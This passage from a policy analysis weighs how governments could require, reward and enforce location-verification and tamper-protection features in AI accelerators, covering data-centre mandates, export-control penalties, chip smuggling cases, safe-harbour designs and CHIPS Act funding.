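At 1 kW per chip, a 100 MW site can power about 100,000 H100s. If servers and cooling raise that to 1.5 kW per chip, it can power about 67,000. Newer chips draw more power, so a modern site would have fewer of them, though each would do more computation. The table assumes 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, or $3 billion.

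| What the site pays for | Cost | Share of the chip bill |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the feature, if the chipmaker sells 1 million chips a year with it | $7m | 0.2% |
| All of the engineering, if no other customer wants the feature | $52m | 1.7% |
| A separate security module for each chip already installed, at an assumed $500 | $50m | 1.7% |
| Replacing every chip already installed | $3bn | 100% |

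Delays and higher chip prices would probably hurt operators more than the cost of the feature. To earn back $3 billion over four years, the site needs about $63 million of revenue a month, so waiting a month for verified chips would delay more revenue than the feature costs even in the second row. If only Nvidia's chips qualified by the deadline, operators would also lose AMD as an alternative, and a 5% price rise would cost this site $150 million. The government could delay the rule until two chipmakers had certified products, but a chipmaker that was behind could hold up the rule by stalling, so a fixed date with long notice is safer.

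### Existing sites and older chips

The Texas Statutes' *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) requires large electricity users to have any equipment needed to cut their power use in an emergency before they connect, but only if they connect after 31 December 2025. This is the easiest version to pass, because nobody has to change a working site. A chip rule that permanently exempted existing buildings would be too lenient, because operators could keep putting unverified chips into them for years. The rule should cover every new chip in a large data centre, whatever the building's age.

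Even then, old chips would remain in use for some time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that hardware takes years to design, and that new accelerators take longer still to displace old ones. If the 100 MW site replaced a fifth of its chips each year, 60,000 unverified chips would still be there after two years. These would hardly affect the chipmaker's incentive, which depends on new sales, but they matter a lot for a treaty because a country could use them for a secret project. Scher and colleagues therefore cover existing chips too, and think that adding security to them might take one to two years if governments already know where they are.

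An outright ban on older chips would be wasteful, because firmware updates could add location checks to many of them. It could also push thousands of unverified chips onto the second-hand market. Scher and colleagues' draft would require countries to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would count retired chips as working until officials certified their destruction. A national rule could adopt both measures.

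*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, in China Economic Review, reports that state-funded sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Case-by-case decisions can spare a nearly finished project, but they also encourage lobbying. A published deadline for each governance feature would be fairer, with sites of more than 100,000 chips going first.

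### Who certifies the chips

Certification requires a laboratory to test each chip model once, and someone to confirm that the chips in the building are that model, with the feature switched on. Existing FIPS 140 laboratories could do much of the testing for keys and tamper protection. An independent auditor could check the installed chips using the random signature checks suggested for Chip Security Act audits. Two audits a year at $50,000 each would cost the 100 MW site $1 a chip annually.

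Warner's bill would similarly give a private standard legal force. It relies on LEED, a green-building rating from the U.S. Green Building Council, and lets two federal agencies approve an equivalent. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two gaps in the bill. Its tax provision applies where at least 20% of a site's use is for AI, without explaining how to calculate this, and it doesn't say which federal agency would collect its fines. A chip rule should avoid both gaps.

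Under Warner's bill, operators that knowingly break the disclosure rules could be fined up to $100,000 a day, or about $3 million a month. An operator that earned $63 million a month from unverified chips would pay that rather than comply. A fine for each unverified chip would be a better deterrent.

### Permits, grid connections, land and taxes

A government doesn't have to pass a free-standing mandate. It could attach the requirement to something that an operator already needs from it.

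**Grid connections** give a government the most leverage, because a data centre without power earns nothing. Texas already attaches technical conditions to them. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires equipment for emergency power cuts and a study fee of at least $100,000. Data centres that can't stay online through brief power disturbances could also be ordered to disconnect, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Because these conditions all protect the grid and a location check doesn't, a state legislature would probably have to give the regulator clear authority to require one. The regulator would also need help from people who understand chips.

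**Building permits** could also require verified chips, but a town council can judge noise and water use, not firmware, so it would have to ask for a federal or state certificate. At the federal level, Sanders' bill would let the Energy Department make future permits depend on compliance with the moratorium.

The chip requirement is simpler to impose on **public land**, where a government can write it into an operator's lease, along with the right to inspect. Lease terms don't bind operators that build on private land, and many would build there if the terms were strict.

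**Tax breaks** could reach nearly every profitable operator. Warner's bill would deny AI data centres bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years, unless the building has a high LEED rating. Congress could use the same wording but require verified chips instead of the rating. For the 100 MW site, deducting $3 billion immediately instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $105 million at a 21% tax rate and 10% interest, or 15 times the site's $7 million share of the feature's cost. But an unprofitable neocloud would gain much less from the tax break, and an operator would probably give it up rather than wait several months for verified chips. King & Spalding expects that Warner's bills won't pass in this Congress but may return in 2027.

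Operators would probably oppose a chip requirement, as they have opposed stricter proposals. Their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, said a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and "slow critical services", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A chip requirement would let construction continue, so this objection would apply only if verified chips were scarce. A government could win over some operators by offering faster grid connections to sites that install the chips. Opening even two weeks earlier would probably be worth more to the 100 MW site than its share of the feature costs.

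### Building in another country

The cost of a cheap governance feature wouldn't make operators locate a data centre abroad. A 100 MW site running all year uses 876 million kWh of electricity, so a price difference of one cent per kWh is worth about $8.8 million a year, which is more than the site's share of the feature's cost. Operators would choose a location mainly for its power, land and permits.

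To avoid having American inspectors verify their training runs, companies might well build their next data centres in countries that don't require it. A single country's rule would then cover less computing than intended. Export controls could limit this, because many foreign sites depend on American chips. Sanders' bill takes this to an extreme by banning exports of AI data-centre hardware to any country without comparable laws. The licence exception suggested earlier for countries that require verification would be a milder version, and would also assure chipmakers of a larger market for the feature.

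China would be harder to include, because its guidance steers state-funded sites towards Chinese chips. A common rule would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and each government would want to test the other's hardware before trusting what it reports. The treaty designs therefore rely partly on inspectors and on monitoring that doesn't depend on the chip, such as measuring a site's power use and network traffic. If governments permanently accepted those methods instead, chipmakers would have less reason to build governance features.

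## Setting penalties for diversion and protection for those who verify

A chipmaker that expects fines for diversion may decide that a governance feature costs less than the fines it avoids. But the export rules punish a company in the chipmaker's position mostly for what it knew, and location checks add to what it knows, so fines can also discourage companies from building those checks. A safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some or all liability if it has taken stated steps, can reduce that problem.

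### Who is liable for a diverted chip

BIS can impose a civil fine on a company that exports a controlled chip without the required licence, even if the company made an honest mistake. Lawyers call this strict liability. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the company acted wilfully, meaning roughly that it knew its conduct was unlawful.

The table compares a company that makes the illegal shipment with one that sold the chips earlier in the chain.

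| Who | What BIS must show for a civil fine | What prosecutors must show for a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Company or reseller that sends chips to China without a licence | It made the shipment | It did so wilfully |
| Chipmaker or server builder that sold to the reseller | It had "knowledge" of the diversion | It took part wilfully |

The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts or deliberately avoided them. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard expects more cases on that basis.

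BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, lists 11 new red flags (signs that a deal may lead to diversion) for AI chips. They include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, an unknown final installation address, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling. The guidance tells sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and to get a written statement of who will use the chips. It recommends site visits or independent auditors, and extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 MW or more. Sellers also can't "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning relevant facts, to avoid needing a licence.

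BIS can also put companies on notice by publishing what it knows. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* makes this point about guidance that some of Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in breach of US rules, and a company that has read the guidance can't easily claim ignorance.

The May 2025 guidance doesn't mention location checks. BIS could add a twelfth red flag for buyers who refuse to switch on a location check that their chips support. Chipmakers would then have a reason to offer the check, because it would help them tell honest buyers from suspicious ones. BIS could do this without new legislation.

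### The maximum penalties

BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS normally raises the fixed figure for inflation every year, but the 2025 adjustment was still the latest in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Effective date of adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*.

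If chips sell for $30,000 each, the fixed figure matters only for sales of six or fewer. On a sale of 10,000 chips, the maximum civil penalty is $600 million. The criminal fine is much smaller, so criminal law mainly deters people who could go to prison.

BIS can also revoke a company's licences or ban it from exporting controlled goods, under a statute quoted in a BIS rule on govinfo. The exporter in the worked example earns $21 billion a year from exports, so even a 1% chance of a one-year ban would cost it $210 million on average. However, banning Nvidia would stop much of America's AI chip trade, and Nvidia knows BIS would be very reluctant to do so, which makes the threat much more credible against a small distributor.

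### When a fine deters

Suppose a seller suspects that a buyer will divert the chips. Its profit on the sale is the price times its margin, and the most BIS can fine it is twice the price. The sale pays on average when:

price × margin > chance of a fine × 2 × price

A fine of twice the sale price deters a seller only if the chance of paying it is more than half the profit margin, whatever the price. At a 70% margin, the chance must be above 35%. For example, a seller who makes $21,000 on a $30,000 chip risks a $60,000 fine, and 21,000 ÷ 60,000 = 35%.

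This assumes that refusing the buyer means losing the sale. In a shortage the seller can sell to someone else, so it gains nothing from the suspicious sale unless the buyer pays extra.

| Seller | Extra profit from the suspicious sale, per chip | Maximum fine | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker with a 70% margin and no other buyer | $21,000 | $60,000 | 35% |
| Same, but half the refused chips find lawful buyers | $10,500 | $60,000 | 17.5% |
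| Same, in a full shortage | $0 | $60,000 | Any chance |
| Same, in a full shortage, but the suspicious buyer pays 5% more | $1,500 | $63,000 | 2.4% |
| Server builder with a 10% margin and no other buyer | $3,000 | $60,000 | 5% |
| Smuggler who buys at $30,000 and resells at $45,000 | $15,000 | $90,000 | 17% |

Fines therefore work better against server builders than against chipmakers, and better against both in a shortage. But a shortage makes fines less effective against smugglers, because it pushes up black-market prices. If the smuggler could resell the chip for $60,000, it would take a 25% chance of a fine to deter them. BIS may also never collect a fine from a shell company in another country.

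The 35% figure also assumes that BIS imposes the maximum, which it often doesn't. Settlements with other companies in the chip and computer hardware business show how much the amounts vary:

| Company | What it sold | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | Over $1.1bn | $300m | About 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Wafers to a Chinese packaging company | $17.1m | $0.5m | 3% |
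| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45m | Over $140m, civil and criminal | About 310% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC, a Chinese foundry | About $126m | $252m | 200% |

A fine at Seagate's rate wouldn't deter a seller with a 70% margin, even if the seller were sure to be fined. That rate may have been enough for Seagate, because BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice the company's profit on the sales. BIS could deter high-margin sellers more reliably by setting fines as a multiple of profit, within the legal maximum.

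These companies all paid penalties for their own sales to organisations on a US trade blacklist, and none paid because a customer diverted an AI chip.

### How much smuggling there is

The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for CNAS. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At $30,000 each, the median comes to $4.2 billion.

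The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, and researchers must work from press reports, Chinese resale listings and court documents. The low end now looks too low. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. If the allegation is true and even a fifth of that was diverted in 2024, this case alone would equal more than 10,000 chips at $30,000 each.

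CSIS cites a much bigger number, over 1 million Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. But Nvidia had weakened these chips to meet the US limits, and it could legally sell some such models to China for part of that time, so the figure is a poor guide to how many restricted chips reached China.

### Who has faced charges

The three defendants in the March 2026 Super Micro case include the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. The company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026) to four counts, including obstruction of justice and conspiracy to break export controls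 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026).

The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The company also had an earlier export-control case over Iran (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

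The government says that it has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Other cases involve resellers and middlemen:

- Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia parts, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.
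- A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026) describes four men who routed chips through Malaysia and Thailand.
- The same letter says Singapore charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips that were officially going to Malaysia.

No chipmaker seems to have faced charges over diverted AI chips. A chipmaker's chance of paying a fine has therefore been close to zero so far, far below 35%.

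### Megaspeed

The case that comes closest to a chipmaker involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported over $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Senator Cotton's office. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal investigation.

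Nvidia's chief executive gave senators another reason for the cut-off, saying Nvidia's own inspections had left the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both accounts could be true, but it matters which came first. Closer checking worked if Nvidia stopped selling because of its inspections, but the threat of enforcement was the main cause if Nvidia stopped because officials had asked for its records.

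Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At $30,000 each, that would be about 26,000 chips, presumably from server builders or other intermediaries. Nvidia's list applies only to its own sales, but a location check in the standard firmware could show where the chips were regardless of who had sold them.

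How hard the government pursued the case is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says the Justice Department requested the pause, and reports no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November. Nvidia's chief executive told senators he didn't recall any federal official questioning him about smuggling, according to CBS News.

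Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspectors. It has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A signed location check would do most of that counting automatically, without relying on a firm that Megaspeed pays.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose 10,000 of the example company's 1 million chips go each year to buyers who divert them. These sales bring in $300 million of revenue and $210 million of profit, and the maximum fine is $600 million. Without a location check, the company has no particular reason to suspect these buyers, so the chance that BIS could prove knowledge might be 5%. The expected fine is then $30 million.

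Suppose the company adds a location check and finds that the chips have gone missing. If it keeps selling to the same buyers, BIS could easily prove knowledge. At an 80% chance of a fine, the expected fine is $480 million, so the company should stop selling to them.

| | Expected profit, normal market | Expected profit, shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't check and keeps selling | $180m | $180m |
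| Company checks and stops selling to these buyers | $0 | $210m |

In a normal market, finding out about diversion costs the company $180 million a year, on top of the cost of the feature. In a shortage, the company gains $30 million by finding out, because lawful buyers take the 10,000 chips. This may partly explain why Nvidia has been willing to expand its monitoring software now, though pressure from Congress is a simpler explanation.

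The rule against self-blinding limits how far a company can use ignorance as a defense. Once a location check exists, refusing to use it on a buyer with several red flags looks like deliberately avoiding the facts. But the rule has much less effect when a buyer looks ordinary, as good smugglers do.

False alarms increase an honest company's legal risk. If 2% of a million chips fail their check for innocent reasons, such as being switched off, the company gets 20,000 alerts. Even if it investigates nearly all of them properly, BIS could later treat one the company misread as an ignored red flag.

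### Three kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour can remove the extra legal risk that comes with collecting the information, but it can't and shouldn't compensate a chipmaker for losing the profit it made from smugglers' orders.

The table uses the same 10,000 diverted chips, but assumes that BIS has become more active and that the company faces a 20% chance of a $600 million fine, or $120 million on average.

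| Design | What the company gets | Conditions | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | No civil fine if a chip with an approved check goes missing | Check stays on; company reports unresolved failures within 14 days and stops selling to the buyer | $120m |
| Reduced fine | Half the usual fine | Check stays on; company keeps records and cooperates | $60m |
| Presumption of care | BIS assumes the company lacked knowledge unless other evidence shows otherwise | Company follows up each failure within a fixed time and has no unresolved red flags | $90m, if the chance of a fine falls to 5% |

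A $70 million feature would be worth building under full immunity or a presumption of care, but only if it drove no buyers away. At the 5% chance of a fine from the earlier example, however, even full immunity would be worth only $30 million. A safe harbour can't be worth more than the liability it removes, so BIS has to make fines a real risk first. A ping-based check costs $13.5 million a year, which immunity would cover once the chance of a fine is above about 2%.

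The presumption of care seems the best of the three. It protects a company that collects information and acts on it, and it leaves BIS free to fine one that ignored other evidence, such as a customer's lack of a working data centre. BIS's chip rules already use presumptions. Since 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip made by a foundry is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for it. None of the three designs should cover wilful violations.

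A chipmaker deciding whether to spend $70 million would want the protection in a regulation or a statute rather than in BIS's penalty guidelines. The guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, state that they confer no rights and that companies aren't entitled to particular settlement terms. BIS also can't promise that the Justice Department won't prosecute.

No bill in Congress seems to contain a safe harbour for verification. Cotton and Representative Huizenga told the Commerce Secretary that anti-diversion methods would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind". But the drafts of their Chip Security Act would require companies to report failed checks without protecting them from liability for what they report. The June 2026 text comes closest, with unspecified "incentives" that Commerce could perhaps use to reduce fines.

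### Disclosure credit and whistleblower rewards

BIS already sets lower starting penalties for companies that report their own violations. For the most serious cases, the starting penalty under its guidelines is up to the legal maximum, or up to half of that if the company reported the violation itself. For ordinary cases, it is up to the full transaction value, or up to half of that with self-reporting.

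For a serious violation involving $300 million in sales, a company could pay up to $300 million if it discloses, or up to $600 million if it hides the violation and BIS finds out. If BIS always charged these amounts, disclosing would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was above 50%. In practice the discount for disclosing can be much larger. GlobalFoundries disclosed its own violation and paid 3% of the value of the sales involved. At that rate the company would pay $9 million, and disclosing would be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught was above 1.5%.

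A company normally gets disclosure credit only if it reports a violation before the government learns of it. If BIS runs the landmark servers used for location checks, it sees a failed check as soon as the chipmaker does, so the chipmaker has nothing left to disclose. BIS could fix this by treating an automatic report from a chip as a disclosure by the company that built the feature.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. An employee whose tip led to a $600 million fine could earn between $60 million and $180 million.

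Rewards on that scale would raise the chance of a fine, and so the value of both governance features and safe harbours. They would work best against companies with assets in the United States, since BIS has to collect the fine before it can share it. But they would also give chipmakers more reason not to collect location records, because employees could report what the records show. Combining the rewards with a presumption of care would help, because a company that promptly reported a failed check would have little to fear from an employee who reported the same thing.

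### How a weak safe harbour could increase smuggling

The main danger is that a company gets protection for a feature that detects very little. Suppose the example company also checks its customers carefully, and without these checks smugglers would get another 3,000 chips a year. Now suppose BIS grants full immunity to any company that offers inventory software, which catches 5% of diverted chips and can be switched off by the operator.

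The company no longer has a legal reason to check its customers, and dropping the checks earns it another $63 million of profit on those 3,000 chips. Smugglers now receive 13,000 chips and the software catches 650 of them, so 12,350 get through instead of 10,000. The company also avoids the $120 million in fines it expected to pay, in return for software it may already have built.

In this example, the feature would have to catch at least 23% of diverted chips to keep smuggling from getting worse. BIS could set a higher bar by paying independent testers to move some chips to another country without telling the chipmaker, and granting protection only for features that flagged, say, 80% of them within a month. It could repeat the test every year and withdraw protection for any feature that smugglers had learned to defeat. Protection should apply chip by chip, so that a company gets none for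 chips that never responded.

Adding a safe harbour to the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would be a mistake if any accepted mechanism qualified. Commerce could accept a company's own periodic statement that it can account for its chips, which would give the company immunity even if it had built nothing.

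## Paying for the features: reimbursement, CHIPS Act awards and government shareholdings

Besides penalising companies that leave out a governance feature, a government can pay them to include one by refunding the engineering cost, funding research, offering a prize or promising money for each finished chip. The US government already spends heavily on chips through the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises domestic production, and since 2025 it has taken shares in some of the companies it subsidises. Very little of that money has gone towards features that let an outsider check a chip.

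### When a refund is enough

In the worked example, the feature costs $70 million for a chipmaker that exports 1 million chips a year. A full government refund would let the company break even only if it lost no buyers. If some buyers left because they distrusted the feature, the payment would also have to cover the profit lost on those sales. The table gives the smallest payment that would leave this exporter, and a company that sells 20,000 chips a year, no worse off if BIS grants no extra licences.

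| Sales lost to distrust | Payment needed, 1 million chips | Payment needed, 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70m | $50.4m |
| 0.1% | $91m | $50.8m |
| 1% | $280m | $54.6m |
| 5% | $1.12bn | $71.4m |

If exporters lose 1% of sales, building the feature accounts for only a quarter of the large exporter's total cost but over 90% of the small exporter's. Reimbursement therefore helps small companies much more. With 5% more licensed sales, the small exporter would still lose $33.6 million by building the feature, but it would gain $16.4 million if the government paid the $50 million engineering cost.

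A refund would make almost no difference to Nvidia, which took in $70 million about every 80 minutes in its October 2026 quarter. The refund might weaken Nvidia's case against a mandate by removing its complaint about engineering costs, but its main complaint is about customers.

If the government refunds whatever a company spends, the company has no reason to keep costs down, and it gets the money even if the feature never ships. A fixed sum paid in instalments as the company meets milestones is better. For example, the government might pay $10 million of a $50 million total when a laboratory approves the design, $15 million when working samples pass testing, and the remaining $25 million once 10,000 chips in customers' data centres are responding correctly to checks.

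The government could pay for the landmark servers used in ping-based location checks. They make up nearly all of the higher published cost estimate, and the chipmaker would then pay only for the firmware.

Refunds work less well for tamper protection because the larger cost may be a delay to a new generation of chips, and no government is likely to insure a company against that. Paying outside developers to create the protection first makes more sense, since a chipmaker could then add a finished design to its next generation.

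### Research grants so far

Most of the money set aside specifically for verifiable AI hardware seems to have come from philanthropists, and the sums are small. In 2024 a funding round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", the verification processors that Aarne and Petrie wrote about, recommended $4.1 million in grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million of it. The largest grants were:

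- $1.34 million to Earendil, for work on security layers and on standards
- $1.23 million to Amodo Design
- $512,000 to the University of Southern California
- $461,000 to TamperSec.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to distribute another $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* lists technologies including workload attestation and a way to verify how many chips are working together. It also lists "offline licensing", which chipmakers would probably not want to adopt. Offline licensing is milder than the operating licence that CNAS discussed, because an unlicensed chip slows down instead of stopping.

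Governments have done less. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study. The second part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the technical options, including changes to the accelerator itself.

None of these grants went to a large chipmaker, but they could still lower its costs. If outside research cut the engineering bill from $50 million to $20 million, the small exporter's total cost at 1% distrust would fall by more than half, and the large exporter's by only 11%.

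The US government has far more research money available. The CHIPS Act set aside $11 billion for research, and the Commerce Department has cancelled awards representing $7.8 billion of it, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The department has since started making new awards, and in July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million (Department of Commerce, 2026). The project closest to governance features is from OBSIDIA Semiconductors, which could get up to $34 million to develop ways of identifying counterfeit and malicious components without damaging them. The project is meant to protect buyers, but an export inspector could perhaps use the same methods to tell a real GPU from a dummy without relying on the chip's key.

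The department is still inviting proposals for "research, prototyping and commercial solutions" in microelectronics. A design for a tamper-resistant key store seems to fit, and the department could fund one without a new law. A $50 million award would be less than 6% of the July total.

### Prizes and promises to buy

With a prize, the government would pay only for success. It could offer $50 million to the first team whose sealed accelerator protects its secret key through six months of attacks by paid testers. A team that expected to spend $10 million would need at least a one-in-five chance of winning to break even on average. Small security firms and universities could compete, and the rules could require the winner to publish the design so that any chipmaker could use it.

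A prize doesn't put the winning design into anyone's chips, though. The conditional tamper-protection mandate suggested for the Chip Security Act could do that. The prize would give outsiders a reason to submit the design that triggers the mandate, as long as the government also made sure someone offered the winning design for sale.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to pay a company for each unit it sells with the feature. If the government offered $100 for each of the first million verified chips, the large exporter would receive $100 million, $30 million more than the feature costs. An exporter of 100,000 chips would receive $10 million towards a cost of $52 million, so the offer would give the least help to the companies with the least money. Paying $520 a chip on each company's first 100,000 chips would instead cover the smaller exporter's whole cost and about three-quarters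 of the larger one's, and the government would pay each company no more than $52 million.

Under CNAS's proposal for advance export market commitments, the government would promise chipmakers access to foreign markets instead of cash. This is usually cheaper for the government. A full refund of $70 million equals the profit on only about 3,300 chips, so an export licence for one medium-sized data centre would be worth as much to the chipmaker and cost taxpayers nothing.

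### Who got the CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion for factories and equipment in the United States. It lets the Commerce Department give grants, loans and loan guarantees, and foreign companies can apply if they build in the US. According to GAO, the department had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects by mid-July 2026. Companies normally get the money in stages, as they finish construction, install equipment or reach production targets. If a company misses its final deadline, the department can ask for the money back.

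Six companies account for roughly nine-tenths of the grants. The sums below are those in the final agreements of late 2024.

| Company | Grant | Role in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9bn | Designs chips and manufactures them |
| TSMC | $6.6bn | Manufactures Nvidia's and AMD's designs |
| Micron | $6.2bn | Makes memory |
| Samsung | $4.7bn | Makes memory and manufactures other companies' designs |
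| Texas Instruments | $1.6bn | Makes simpler chips, such as those that manage power |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.5bn | Manufactures less advanced designs |

Nvidia and AMD, which would have to build the features, received no CHIPS Act awards because they own no chip factories. The awards went to companies that manufacture the chips or their memory. Intel is the exception because it also sells AI accelerators, though it has a tiny share of that market. It describes itself as the only American company that both designs and manufactures leading-edge logic chips.

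### Which conditions lasted

CHIPS Act grants have always come with conditions. A company that takes one can't substantially expand its advanced chipmaking in China or a few other countries for ten years, and the law limits joint research with certain foreign organisations. The Commerce Department added its own terms under the Biden administration, including profit sharing and workforce policies.

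In August 2025 the Commerce Department rewrote Intel's grant agreement. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the department dropped the construction milestones, the profit sharing and any workforce rules that the law didn't require. Intel still has to obey the limits on expansion and joint research, and it still can't spend the money on dividends or factories abroad, because those rules come from the statute. If Commerce required a governance feature only in its own contracts, it could drop the requirement just as quickly, so Congress should write the requirement into the law.

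The department could still add conditions to the existing grants if companies agreed. It had paid out only $13.1 billion by April 2026, leaving about $18 billion unpaid. It can't refuse to pay a company that meets its milestones, but companies often want changes to their agreements. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the department amended its agreements with 14 companies, giving one of them two more years to finish both of its projects. The department could ask for something in return for such changes, and in several cases it has asked for shares.

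### What a foundry could add or record

A foundry can't add a location check because it can't write Nvidia's firmware. But it handles every accelerator, and it could do three useful things.

A foundry knows how many working chips of each design it has delivered, and it could report that number to BIS. BIS could then compare it with the number of public keys the chipmaker had registered. If the foundry had delivered 1 million chips and the chipmaker had registered 980,000 keys, someone would have to explain the other 20,000 chips. The count would also be a reliable starting point for the chip register that CSET recommends, because it would come from a company that doesn't sell to resellers.

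A foundry can permanently record a serial number in each chip by burning tiny fuses when it tests its wafers. An inspector could then trace a chip back to its wafer even if someone had changed the label on the server.

The government could also pay once to develop a ready-made key store that every customer of a foundry could use. Foundries give their customers libraries of tested circuit blocks. If TSMC's library included a version of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, with level 3 protection under FIPS 140, a small chip designer could add it without paying for all of the engineering itself.

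TSMC's big customers might object to the counting, and Samsung could try to win them by promising not to do it. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the only foundries outside China with the most advanced processes, all received large grants, so Commerce could ask all three at once. The condition should apply to the whole company, as the limit on expansion in China does, because covering only the subsidised American factories would miss most of TSMC's output, which comes from Taiwan.

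### The Intel shares

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, which includes the full agreement, says the Commerce Department would receive 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion. Most of this was grant money Intel was already due to receive. The price was $20.47 a share, when the market price was $24.80.

Another $3.2 billion of the total was for Secure Enclave, and the government gets the corresponding shares only as it pays that money. Intel describes Secure Enclave as a programme to expand trusted manufacturing for the US government. Despite the name, it isn't a security feature in a chip.

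The government also received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own foundry business falls below 51%. They seem intended to discourage Intel from selling its factories.

Under its agreement with Intel, the government holds ordinary shares with votes, but Commerce has promised to vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations. However, Fortune (2025) and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), described the shares as non-voting.

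So if another shareholder proposed that Intel put a location check in all its AI accelerators and the board opposed it, Commerce would have to vote against the proposal, even if BIS wanted the feature.

Neither the share agreement nor the amended grant seems to require any security feature in Intel's chips. Commerce can change the share agreement without Intel's consent if a new federal statute requires it, so Congress could have such a requirement added. But Congress could just as easily require the feature from every chipmaker.

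### Later holdings

The government has since taken or agreed to take shares in many smaller companies. In December 2025 it moved to take a $150 million stake in xLight, a start-up developing lasers, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes metals for magnets, gave the government shares worth $277 million in exchange for a grant of the same size. In May 2026 NIST announced funding for quantum computing companies, including up to $100 million for Rigetti, with the government taking a minority stake in each (NIST, 2026). SandboxAQ, which uses AI to find new materials, followed in June. The seven companies in the July announcement will also have to give up shares if they receive final awards.

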